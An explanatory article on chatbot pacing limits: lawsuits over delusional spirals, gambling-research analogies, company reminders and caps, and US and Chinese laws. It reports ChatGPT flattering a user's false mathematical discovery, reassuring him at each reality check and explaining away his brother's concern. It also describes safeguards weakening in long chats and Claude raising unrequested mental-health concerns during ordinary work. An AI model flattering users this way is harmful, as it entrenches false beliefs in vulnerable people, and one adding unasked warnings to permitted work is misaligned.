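# Should chatbots limit the pace and length of conversations to protect vulnerable users?

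## Pacing limits and the argument for borrowing them from gambling

A chatbot replies to every message, at any hour, so a conversation with one has no natural end. Since 2025, doctors, journalists and lawyers have described people who came to hold false and sometimes dangerous beliefs over very long chatbot conversations. One proposed remedy is a pacing limit, meaning any measure that interrupts, shortens or slows a session. Gambling regulators have used such limits for years, and companies and lawmakers have begun to apply them to chatbots.

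Allan Brooks's case is among the best documented. An entrepreneur in Ontario who reports no earlier mental illness, he had used OpenAI's ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and recipes. In May 2025 he asked it to explain pi simply, and the conversation moved on to number theory and physics. Within three weeks he believed that he had founded a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption behind global payments, and he was writing to warn the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in his suit against OpenAI, he spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, puts the length at over a million words. That is about fourteen hours a day and 55 words a minute, counting both sides.

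Brooks had doubts throughout. His lawyers count more than 50 times that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check, and it reassured him each time. When he wrote that the work obsessed him from waking to falling asleep, ChatGPT praised obsession "in its purest and most sacred form", and the complaint faults the product for not suggesting a break then. He stopped believing in the discovery for other reasons. He recalled in a radio report from WAER (2026) that his certainty was shaken when none of the agencies answered. He then described the discovery to Google's chatbot Gemini, which put the chance of its being true near zero.

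Much of this comes from one side's pleading in a case that is now part of *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a coordinated group of suits against OpenAI in the Superior Court of California. However, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the chat logs in full, and his proposed remedies included gentle nudges to end long sessions and start fresh ones. OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that the exchanges involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since made changes, including encouraging breaks.

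*Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025) describes a parallel suit involving Jacob Irwin, a Wisconsin man who came to believe he had found a theory of faster-than-light travel. According to the filing, Irwin went from 10 to 15 uses of ChatGPT a day to more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours, roughly one every two minutes around the clock, and later spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities.

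### Four kinds of limit

A break reminder suggests a pause, and the user can dismiss it at once. A forced break shuts the user out for a period, whatever they choose. A session cap sets a maximum time or number of messages per session or per day. The last kind of limit leaves the session open but slows its tempo, by making each spin take longer in gambling or by adding seconds before a chatbot's reply appears.

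These kinds of tool overlap in practice. A message on a gambling screen also halts play while it is displayed, and a player may learn of a spending limit only from a message. Because of this overlap, *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2016) sorts each tool by its main purpose, which is sensible here too.

Limits also differ in who decides. An alarm someone sets to get off the sofa is a voluntary limit, while closing time at a pub is mandatory for everyone in it. The effect of voluntary tools depends a good deal on uptake, the share of users who switch the tool on or act on it. A mandatory rule may bind the company but leave the user free. New Zealand, for example, requires gambling machines in venues to interrupt play with a message at least once every 30 minutes, but the player can read it and carry on. A law that requires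 a chatbot company to display break reminders works in the same way, and is much weaker than one that requires the session to end.

### What the limits should prevent

The harm at issue is belief entrenchment, which means growing certainty in a false belief together with less openness to contrary evidence. Both can in principle be measured. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026), a paper from a psychosis research department at King's College London, proposes asking people after a short conversation how certain they feel and whether they would still consider counterevidence. Brooks is a mixed case by that test. His certainty grew, but he never stopped asking for contrary evidence, although for most of the three weeks he asked for it in the wrong place.

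Entrenchment in a chat often takes the form of a delusional spiral, in which the user and chatbot strengthen each other's false claims. Jared Moore, a computer scientist who studied transcripts of 19 such conversations, describes the pattern in Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’*. The user offers a grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea, and the chatbot affirms it and sometimes adds to it, as warmly as a friend would but without pushing back. Moore attributes this to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its replies less accurate, which results from training the models to please.

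Three neighbouring conditions are easy to confuse with entrenchment, and a pacing limit might act on one of them without touching the belief.

The amount of time someone spends with a chatbot doesn't determine whether they form false beliefs. A programmer may use one for ten hours a day without coming to believe anything false, while a short conversation may be enough to entrench a false belief in someone else. But very heavy use also causes other harms, such as lost sleep and neglected work, so a limit could help even if it didn't change anyone's beliefs.

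Emotional dependence concerns the user's relationship with the chatbot. Morrin describes users who withdraw from other people as they focus more narrowly on the chatbot, and notes that this can happen even when no single reply is unsafe. Dependence involves no false belief, since a person can rely on a chatbot for comfort while knowing quite well what it is. But it may contribute to entrenchment, because the user loses touch with friends who might object.

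Clinical psychosis is a state in which a person loses some contact with reality, typically with delusions or hallucinations, and only a clinical assessment can establish it. The popular label "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis. Entrenchment is a process that may end in psychosis, accompany an episode already under way, or stop well short of one. Irwin's medical records, as quoted in his lawsuit, list fixed beliefs, grandiose hallucinations and paranoid thinking. Brooks held a false belief for three weeks and lost a good part of his reputation over it, then gave up the belief when a second chatbot contradicted the first.

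### Who is vulnerable, and who can tell

A vulnerable user here means one who is more likely than most to form an entrenched false belief in conversation or to come to harm through it. One automated test of chatbots that Morrin describes simulates users with depression, psychosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder, mania or insecure attachment, and the paper recommends adding neurodivergence, eating disorders and body dysmorphia. It also recommends tests on users with no apparent vulnerability. The two lawsuits suggest why, since screening users by psychiatric history would have missed both Irwin, who is on the autism spectrum but had no previous diagnosis of mental illness, and Brooks, who had no diagnosis of any kind.

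Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients, written between December 2022 and April 2026, for mentions of AI, then read the records of those with a diagnosis of psychosis. They judged that chatbot use had made psychotic symptoms worse in 28 people. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of them were in their first episode of psychosis. Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean summary of the study, gives the count as 17 of the 28, compared with 17.6% of a group of 17 patients who used chatbots in everyday ways. In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot had amplified existing distorted thinking, while only three cases seemed to involve a chatbot setting off symptoms in someone who had none.

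So the typical patient in this small group was already becoming ill but had no earlier episode on record to warn anyone. The numbers come from one medical center and probably miss cases, since a doctor who never asks about chatbots won't record their use. Everyone in the sample was already a mental health patient, so it would not have included Brooks before May 2025.

The conversation itself also doesn't reliably show who is vulnerable. Two people can type much the same words in very different states of mind, and Morrin adds that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Santa Clara University quotes this figure alongside a total of 800 million weekly users, which would mean about 560,000 people. The estimate covers signs in the text, whatever their cause, and leaves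 out anyone whose false belief sounds reasonable in writing.

If nobody can identify vulnerable users beforehand, a limit has to apply to everyone or take effect only when a user shows some sign of trouble. Gambling regulators have faced the same choice.

### Why gambling is the usual comparison

Borrowing from gambling is appealing partly because its research offers evidence that chatbot research can't yet match. Researchers have tested messages, breaks and limits on gamblers for well over a decade. Because online operators log every bet, some of the studies in Harris and Griffiths' review cover hundreds of thousands of real sessions.

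The comparison also rests on a theory about what continuous play does to gamblers. They often enter a state of dissociation, an absorbed, trance-like condition in which they lose track of time and may feel as if they were outside themselves. Harris and Griffiths trace the explanation through two earlier accounts. Anderson and Brown proposed that the arousal of play narrows attention to the game, so that players are rewarded with escape from whatever is distressing in their lives as well as with any winnings. Jacobs widened this into a general theory of addiction, in which people prone to addiction have chronically low or high arousal and return to the activity because the dissociation it produces brings their arousal back to a bearable level. Someone in that state is not comparing the money and time they have spent with what they had meant to spend. A break interrupts the trance and gives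 the player a chance to reconsider.

A rival theory, McConaghy's behaviour completion model, predicts nearly the opposite. It holds that repeating an activity many times forms a pattern in the brain, and that a cue can then trigger a drive to complete the activity. Interrupting it causes an unpleasant craving, and the person goes back to finish. If the model is right, a pause on its own could leave a gambler keener to play than before.

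The chatbot cases show signs of dissociation. Brooks forgot to eat, and Irwin told ABC News that a man who believes he alone can prevent a catastrophe will not let himself sleep. However, a break in gambling aims to restore control over time and money, whereas a break in a chatbot conversation would target a belief. Gamblers can also hold false beliefs, such as that skill can influence a random draw, and some on-screen messages try to correct them. But a chatbot, unlike a slot machine, can supply a new argument for the user's belief at every turn.

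Researchers on responsible gambling disagree about how intrusive protective measures should be. Under the Reno model, the decision to gamble belongs to the gambler, and protective measures should inform that choice, disturb recreational players as little as possible and focus on groups at risk. The public health model treats gambling harm as a problem of whole populations, so limits such as mandatory breaks, mandatory loss limits and shorter opening hours should apply to everyone.

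The second school can draw on the total consumption model from alcohol research, which holds that the number of heavy users rises and falls with average use. When everyone gambles a little more, people just below a harmful level cross it. Harris and Griffiths cite British figures of 0.5% of adults with a gambling problem and a further 4.2% at risk of one, so many more people were close to a harmful level than already past it. For chatbots, a reminder that the user can dismiss is a Reno measure, and a daily cap on all accounts is a public health measure.

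### The case for limits in four premises

Supporters of pacing limits seldom set out their argument step by step. In its strongest form, the argument depends on four claims, all of which must be true. For example, even a limit that everyone obeyed would not protect users from false beliefs unless long conversations helped cause them.

1. Long or rapid conversation helps to cause entrenchment and does not merely accompany it. There are several ways in which it might. The model reads the earlier text of the conversation, its context, before each reply, so that past flattery can shape what comes next; OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long chats; and a user who talks all night does not sleep. But the link could also run the other way, because a man who thinks he has found the secret of time travel will naturally want to talk about it. Or a third thing may produce both.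 Mania brings sleeplessness, torrents of words and grandiose ideas with or without a chatbot, and Irwin's 1,400 messages could be a symptom as easily as a cause.

2. A limit really shortens or slows use. The user has to stop when the reminder appears, or be unable to get round the cap, and must not make up the lost time later in the day or on another service. Total use is what counts here, across every device, account and company. Brooks already knew how to open a rival chatbot, which in his case was fortunate.

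3. An interruption weakens the belief and does not just postpone its growth. This is a claim about the user's mind after the pause. Certainty has to be lower, or openness to contrary evidence greater, and some of that change must survive the next session. A night's sleep might do it, or a conversation with someone sceptical. Yet Brooks's brother told him he seemed manic, and Brooks took the remark back to ChatGPT, whose reply explained it away.

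4. The cost to other users is proportionate. Most people in a long session are working, studying, writing or keeping themselves company, and a limit that applies to all of them interrupts a great many for the sake of a few. How many depends on where the limit starts, since a cap that begins after six hours touches far fewer people than a reminder after one. What they lose depends on what they were doing. A broken train of thought is a small price for preventing a psychiatric emergency, but a forced break could also cut off someone who is in distress at three in the morning and has nobody else awake to talk to.

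## Which time limits and reminders chatbots already have

Most pacing limits on chatbots in late 2026 are messages that the user can dismiss. Hard caps apply mainly to minors, and the strictest one required by law, in California, doesn't take effect until July 2027. An adult in the position of Brooks or Irwin can still talk to a chatbot all night, limited only by the message quotas that companies use to ration computing power.

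### Microsoft's cap on Bing chat

The best-known cap on adults, and one of the oldest, dates from February 2023, when Microsoft was testing a chat mode for its Bing search engine with a limited group of users. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a notice to those testers, announced a maximum of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, with each turn consisting of one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to reset the conversation. Windows Central's *Microsoft limits Bing AI chatbot to just 5 messages per topic* explained that after the fiftieth, Bing stopped answering until the next day.

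Microsoft said it limited Bing chats because very long sessions could confuse the model. Search Engine Journal reported that replies could become repetitive or unhelpful in sessions of 15 or more questions. A New York Times columnist had also just published a two-hour conversation in which Bing told him it loved him.

The session cap therefore addressed a problem with the chatbot but did not make users take a break, since they could click a broom icon to clear the context and start a new session at once. Only the daily limit forced anyone to stop. It would have severely restricted Irwin, whose 1,400 messages in 48 hours averaged at least seven times the daily allowance, even if that count includes ChatGPT's replies.

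Microsoft expected few people to mind, since most found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. But testers objected, and within days the company raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, according to My TechDecisions. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* acknowledged that the cap, which applied to everyone, was a response to "a handful of cases" and that many users wanted longer chats back. By June 2023, less than four months after introducing the cap, Microsoft had raised it to 30 turns per session and 300 per day.

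### What companies do now

OpenAI introduced break reminders in ChatGPT on August 4, 2025, about two months after Brooks's three weeks ended. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows an example, a pop-up box headed "Just checking in" with the text "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" It has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The first dismisses the reminder, and neither is labeled as a way to end the session. OpenAI said the box would appear "during long sessions" and that the company would keep adjusting the timing, but it didn't give a number of minutes or messages.

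In the same post, OpenAI says it judges success less by time spent than by whether people got what they came for, though it does track whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Those aims are compatible for most users, since someone who takes a break and comes back the next day has presumably found the product useful. But when someone in a delusional spiral comes back after a break, they are only resuming the spiral.

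On August 26, 2025, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long chats, a problem that break reminders don't address. In the company's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, then give an answer that breaks its own rules many messages later. A user who takes a break and returns to the same chat resumes with the same context. Bing's broom icon cleared the context but didn't give the user a break.

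Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, has imposed the strictest limit of any large chatbot company, though only on minors. After several lawsuits over harm to teenagers, it announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for people under 18. It first limited them to two hours a day, then lowered the limit to zero by late November. Adults get a notice after an hour on the platform. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) lists these measures alongside those of five other companies. Meta's include daily time limits that parents can set for teenagers. OpenAI's parental controls let a parent choose hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT.

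In 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude discovered that the company was adding instructions to their messages once a conversation became long. Claude was to avoid flattery, examine dubious theories critically and watch for signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality. Users complained that Claude turned cold partway through a conversation, or raised concerns about their mental health while they were writing fiction or doing ordinary work. Unlike a break reminder, these instructions change the chatbot's replies, but they do not limit how long the user can continue.

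No company appears to have published an evaluation of its reminders. OpenAI's announcement came out on launch day and contains no results. The committee's list describes what each company introduced but gives no evidence that any of it worked. A useful evaluation would report at least how many people stopped when the reminder appeared and how soon they came back, both of which OpenAI could measure from its own logs. It would be harder to find out whether users' beliefs had changed, since somebody would have to ask them.

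### Reminders that the law requires

California's SB 243 made break reminders a legal requirement. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) records that the bill was chaptered, or entered into the statute book, on October 13, 2025. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must display a notice at least every three hours during a continuing interaction, suggesting a break and stating that the chatbot is not human. The minor can then continue. A known minor who chatted for fourteen hours a day, as Brooks did, could expect four reminders. New Zealand's gambling machines must interrupt play six times as often as the California law requires.

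The duty applies to companion chatbots, which the statute defines as systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. This definition seems to fit Character.AI, and according to the committee's analysis, general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Gemini could also meet it.

New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, has the same three-hour interval but requires a different message. At the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours as it continues, companies must tell both adults and minors that they are not communicating with a human. The notice doesn't have to mention a break. It might help a person who has come to believe that a chatbot is conscious, but Brooks, whose false belief was about mathematics, had little need to be told that ChatGPT was software.

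Most state laws resemble New York's in this respect. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the statutes that twelve states had passed by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, while those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington start in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI system. Some states require only one disclosure at the start, while others require repeated or persistent notices during long conversations.

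All twelve state laws also require a procedure for detecting suicidal statements and referring the user to help. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include tools for parents to manage screen time. Like Meta's controls, these tools leave the decision about time to the parent. The number of state laws is therefore a misleading measure of how widely American law limits the length of conversations.

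In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction. The rules would require providers to prompt any user to pause after two hours of continuous use, with a pop-up window or something similar. The reminder would cover adults and appear an hour sooner than California's reminder for minors, but it would still be only a prompt.

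### California's cap for minors

In September 2026, California moved from requiring reminders for minors to requiring time limits when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents have sued OpenAI. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from July 1, 2027, companion chatbots must by default limit anyone under 18 to one hour per continuous session and two hours per day. Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change these limits.

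The company must also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default, although the rules on memory are looser for users aged 16 and 17. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or using excessive praise. Because the law combines a time cap with limits on memory and sycophancy, it will be difficult to tell which part was responsible if it reduces harm.

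The hourly limit is weaker than it looks because the statute sets no minimum gap between sessions. A child might be able to stop for a minute and then begin a second hour. According to the committee's summary, an earlier version limited time on "a single conversation", so a child could perhaps have avoided the limit by opening a new chat. The final wording prevents this, but the daily total is still the main limit on a child's use. That total covers only the chatbots under one company's control, so a child who has spent two hours with ChatGPT can still spend two more with Gemini.

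The cap could also apply to adults. A company must either determine each user's age or apply the child protections to everyone, and if it applies them to everyone, it can lift the time limits only for users it actually knows are adults. Companies have a commercial reason to check ages instead. Still, this is the only provision in American law that could limit an adult who has shown no sign of trouble to two hours a day.

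SB 1119 deletes SB 243's three-hour reminder and gives no delayed date for the deletion, but the new limits don't take effect until July. If the deletion takes effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for a California bill signed the year before, the state will have no statutory break reminder for six months. Legislators may have removed the older duties because the trade group TechNet had complained that the bill overlapped with SB 243.

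### New York's rules on memory and flattery

New York's second law, S9051B, contains no time limit or break reminder. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that a company may offer only to users it has established to be adults. They include flattery and sycophancy, claims to human feelings, and outputs that put user engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

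One of the twelve concerns length indirectly. With a minor, the chatbot may not use information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters if it learned this more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. In a single conversation, the rule would have no effect for the first twelve hours. After that, the chatbot would have to stop using the child's earliest personal disclosures, but the conversation could continue.

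This resembles Bing's clearing of the context but is narrower. It would stop a chatbot from bringing up a teenager's confession of loneliness day after day. It might do little about a user's grand theory of physics, which is not a health matter or obviously a personal one, even though that could be the most important thing for the chatbot to forget. The ban on sycophancy would be more relevant there because it applies from the first reply.

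### A forced break that did not become law

California legislators also considered a forced break that depends on what the user writes. Assemblymember Gail Pellerin introduced the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act in February 2026. In the original version, a companion chatbot that detected a user stating an intent to harm themselves or others would first respond with sympathy and a hotline number. If the user repeated or escalated the statement, the chatbot would have to stop conversing for 20 minutes.

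The amended version, in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), replaced the 20-minute pause with an open-ended one. A second such statement within 72 hours would trigger the pause, which would last until a human moderator had read the exchange and decided what to do. Meanwhile, the screen would show crisis contacts and explain that the pause was meant to interrupt rumination. The company could not present it as a punishment. The bill passed the Assembly but stalled in the Senate, where a committee cancelled its final scheduled hearing in June at its author's request.

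The bill's findings come closer than anything else in these bills to explaining how a pause works. They describe crises as periods of narrowed thinking and hyperfocus, often without fixed intent, and cite crisis counselling research in which a timed pause reduced emotional intensity and impulsivity. This resembles the dissociation theory of gambling. But evidence that a pause helps with an impulse to harm oneself, which may pass in 20 minutes, does not necessarily mean a pause would help someone convinced that they have overturned modern physics, because that conviction can last for weeks.

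CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, objected that the definition of a crisis statement could include speech that doesn't express a crisis, and that human review would expose people's most sensitive conversations. It wanted the law to set safety outcomes and let companies decide how to meet them.

The main legal measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Who is covered | Trigger | Effect on the user | Status in December 2026 |
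|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Known minors | Every 3 hours | Break reminder and AI notice; can continue | In force; deleted by SB 1119 |
| New York's 2025 companion law | All users | Start, then every 3 hours | AI notice; can continue | In force |
| California SB 1119 | Under-18s, or everyone if the company does not determine age | 1 hour per session, 2 hours per day | Must stop unless a parent has changed the setting | Limits begin July 2027 |
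| New York S9051B | Anyone not established to be an adult | Personal information over 12 hours old or from an earlier session | Chatbot may not use it; can continue | Begins January 2027 |
| California AB 1988 | All users | Second crisis statement in 72 hours | Must wait for human review | Stalled in the Senate |
| China's draft rules | All users | 2 hours of continuous use | Prompt to pause; can continue | Proposed in December 2025 |

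### The dispute over copying rules from social media

Lawmakers have mostly defended these measures as protection for children, and suicide is the harm they mention most. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-authored SB 1119, justified the bill by citing a youth mental health crisis that she said every parent of teenagers knew at first hand. At the same signing, Newsom said that "parents can't compete" with technology companies' engineering and algorithms. The New York Assembly passed S9051B unanimously. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, argued that legislators had to prevent more deaths like Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

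False beliefs are a less prominent part of the argument. The committee's analysis of SB 1119 has a passage on "chatbot psychosis" that cites researchers at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London, who describe the delusional spiral as an "echo chamber of one". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026) gives a similar account to justify the forced break. But these spirals can happen at any age, and the best-documented ones involve adults, whom SB 1119's cap mostly doesn't cover.

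The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would require children under 13 to use chatbots through family accounts, with time and memory limits on the most protective setting by default. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) justifies these limits by the risk of "chatbot drift" in prolonged conversations. This is the clearest statement of the first premise of the case for limits, that length itself is dangerous. Microsoft gave the same reason for the Bing cap.

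The most direct objection to time limits is that legislators are reusing rules that failed on social media. Ambrose (2026) made this argument in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. States had nearly 100 chatbot bills by August 2026, and in Ambrose's view many of them simply copied age verification, content restrictions and bans from social media rules. ITIF (2026) called these policies "proven ineffective" in a statement.

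Ambrose argues that a government cap on chatbot time overrides parents, who know their own children, and may violate the First Amendment by restricting access to speech. Ambrose adds that children can get around a cap by opening a second account or borrowing a friend's. Ambrose compares SB 243's three-hour reminder to the "Are you still watching?" prompt on streaming services, sees no reason to make it compulsory for chatbots alone, and expects that most people would click through such notices as they do with cookie banners.

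The objection about evasion is serious, and SB 1119 makes evasion even easier by totalling time separately for each company. The complaint about parents is weaker against that law, because a parent can adjust every default. It does hold for teenagers whose parents never link an account, since they have to keep the state's settings. Ambrose also recommends that companies offer time limits as a parental control, and criticises the CHATBOT Act for requiring what most platforms already have. The disagreement is therefore largely about who should set the limit, and evidence that limits don't work would also weaken the case for voluntary ones.

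Ambrose traces time limits to the belief that chatbots are addictive, which the report says current research does not support. That may be a fair criticism of some bills, but it doesn't address the senators' concern about drift, because a chatbot could become less reliable over a long conversation even if the user isn't addicted to it. People may well ignore break reminders as they do cookie banners. Gambling researchers have tested on-screen messages in a setting much closer to chatbot use.

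Objections to New York's law are mainly about its breadth. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* warned that an earlier version would cover homework tools, accessibility software and coding assistants. The final text exempts customer service, research and technical tools, but only if they can't respond on other topics, so general-purpose assistants don't qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, raised a case that Brinsa thinks should trouble even the law's supporters. If a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a candy bar the next, the chatbot may not be allowed to connect the two.

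The industry was divided over limits. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called SB 1119 too prescriptive and opposed it unless legislators amended it. The American Innovators Network argued that startups would bear a disproportionate share of the cost. OpenAI supported the law. It had already built parental controls, so the new duties probably cost it less than they would a small competitor.

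No regulator appears to have evaluated a chatbot reminder or cap either, so neither side could cite results from chatbots. SB 1119 may eventually produce such results. It requires large companies to undergo independent child safety audits, the first by January 1, 2029. The auditors must describe how the company tested whether its protective measures work. The full reports will be confidential, but each company must publish a high-level summary. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

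## Do warning messages during play change gambling?

Warning messages persuade a few gamblers to stop immediately, but the two large Danish field experiments found no fall in how much people gambled over the following weeks. Laboratory studies report much more favourable results. The difference matters for chatbots because most of their limits so far are also messages that users can dismiss.

### How a pop-up message works

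The operator's software counts minutes, games or money and shows a message when the count reaches a threshold. Some messages vanish after a few seconds, while others stay until the player presses "OK" or "Continue". A message can do more than cause a short pause only if the player notices it, reads it, learns or remembers something because of it, and then acts on it while the game is still open.

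The simplest messages report time or money, such as hours logged in or the net loss so far. Others correct a false belief about odds, for example by explaining that the next spin does not depend on the last one. Self-appraisal messages are questions, such as "Do you need to think about taking a break?", used in the hope that players will take their own answer more seriously than a warning. Normative messages compare the player with other people, usually to point out that few of them play for so long. OpenAI's reminder combines a vague report of time ("a while") with a self-appraisal question.

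Much of the research compares one wording with another. Gaudett, Pellizzari and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 studies in *Evaluating the effectiveness of responsible gambling messages* and concluded that players prefer self-appraisal messages and that these promote safer gambling better than informative ones. But a message can work better than the alternatives and still have little effect.

### The favourable evidence

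The case for pop-ups rests largely on a 2021 meta-analysis of 18 studies of messages that appeared during play. Its results are given as Hedges' g, which is the difference between the average for people who saw the message and the average for a comparison group, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals vary), with a small correction for small samples. If gamblers in the comparison group staked £20 on average, with a standard deviation of £10, a g of 0.5 would mean that those who saw the message staked about £15.

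The pooled effect on behaviour, such as money staked or speed of play, was g = 0.505 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.746). The effect on cognition was 0.413 (0.115 to 0.707). Cognition here covers false beliefs, awareness of time, dissociation and whether people remembered the message. Both effects are moderate by the usual convention.

These averages are hard to apply because results varied so much between studies. About 82% of the variation in the behavioural results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, and it was not explained by whether the setting was a laboratory or a real one. The content of the messages may explain some of it. The five studies with effects above 1 all used messages about the player's own gambling, while those that found no effect tended to use generic messages. Only two of the 18 studies followed people up after the session, one for a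 week and the other for two.

Fourteen of the studies took place entirely in laboratories, and seven used university students. *The impact of pop-up warning messages of losses on expenditure* (McGivern, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) is typical. The researchers gave 45 students £1,000 in play money for online roulette, which they had rigged so that everyone lost. Most bets were fixed at £50, but after each of four messages students could choose how much to bet, up to £100. Students who were shown their losses bet less on those four occasions than students who were shown a general warning that gambling is financially risky. The general warning did no better than a box that said "Press OK to Continue".

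Publication bias could also have inflated the average, since researchers are less likely to publish a study that finds no effect. Standard statistical checks showed no sign of this and, if anything, implied that the missing studies had larger effects than the published ones. But these checks are unreliable when studies are few and their results vary this widely, and only 12 unpublished studies with no effect would bring the behavioural average down to 0.2, a small effect. There are also null results, such as *Information is not enough*, a preprint in which messages giving the percentage of money lost made no difference to how 40 gamblers played a virtual slot machine.

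### A message after 1,000 slot games

One study in the meta-analysis shows that a moderate effect can make little difference in practice. Auer and Griffiths (2015), in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, used records from a real gambling website that showed a message to anyone who played 1,000 slot games in a row, which takes about an hour. The message originally read, "You have now played 1,000 slot games. Do you want to continue?" In September 2013 the operator replaced it with a longer message, written by the researchers, which added that few people play so many games, that the chance of winning doesn't rise with time, and that taking a break often helps.

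Players ended 75 of 11,232 sessions (0.67%) as soon as the original message appeared, and 169 of 11,878 (about 1.4%) as soon as the reworded message appeared. The new wording roughly doubled the share of sessions that ended, but more than 98% still continued.

The odds of stopping were 2.13 times as high under the new wording, which Auer and Griffiths converted into a standard effect size of 0.42, close to the average in the meta-analysis. In an earlier study of the original message, 45 of 4,205 long sessions ended at exactly 1,000 games after the operator introduced the message, compared with 5 of 4,220 before. This ninefold increase produced one of the five effects above 1 in the meta-analysis, even though about 99% of the sessions continued.

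The comparison of wordings was not randomised. It compared three months before the change with three months after it, and some players may have responded simply because the box looked new. Most players who stopped at least once also ignored the message in another session (59 of 71 under the original wording and 98 of 139 under the new one). Auer and Griffiths concluded that such messages influence only a small number of gamblers.

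### The Danish experiments

The strongest test of whether messages reduce gambling overall comes from Denmark. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do behaviorally informed pop-up messages curb problematic gambling behavior* (2023) describes two randomised experiments with real customers of two gambling websites. One covered 11,064 casino players over eight weeks in 2020, and the other covered 3,089 sports bettors over about five weeks in 2022.

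Both sites already showed customers a "reality check" after every hour of continuous play, with the time, the amount staked and the net win or loss. Players had to dismiss it to keep playing. The industry association agreed to suspend this message for the experiment, so that one group on each site saw no message. A second group kept the reality check, and a third saw tips on healthy gambling habits, some of them about chance. The remaining casino players would get a single warning if they played a lot and had recently increased their play. The remaining bettors received a statement of their wins and losses every two weeks.

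The table gives the change in turnover (the total amount staked) compared with the group that saw no message. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a difference at least this large if the message had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| Players | Message | All players | Top quarter by earlier turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casino | Hourly reality check | +4.5% (0.26) | −9.7% (0.23) |
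| Casino | Healthy habits | +0.3% (0.94) | −0.8% (0.92) |
| Casino | High-activity warning | +8.9% (0.02) | −3.0% (0.70) |
| Betting | Hourly reality check | +2.1% (0.72) | −3.9% (0.74) |
| Betting | Healthy habits | +5.5% (0.34) | +8.3% (0.48) |
| Betting | Fortnightly statement | +4.6% (0.43) | −11.4% (0.32) |

No message significantly reduced turnover, and the authority found no reduction in time spent or number of bets. The only significant change was an increase among casino players assigned to the warning. This is weak evidence that the warning made people gamble more, because many players in that group would never have met the conditions for seeing it, and one significant result in six comparisons may be due to chance.

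The results for all players are fairly precise. For the hourly reality check on the casino site, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the data are compatible with a fall of 3% but not of 20%. The results are much less certain for the heaviest players. Their 9.7% fall could be due to chance, but the real fall could also be as much as a quarter. The experiments therefore don't rule out a useful effect on the heaviest players, who most need one.

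The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority made the messages easy to dismiss because it wanted to test the effect of the information alone. A more disruptive message might have worked by annoying people. Because it is easy to dismiss, the hourly reality check closely resembles a chatbot's break reminder.

### Why the laboratory and the field disagree

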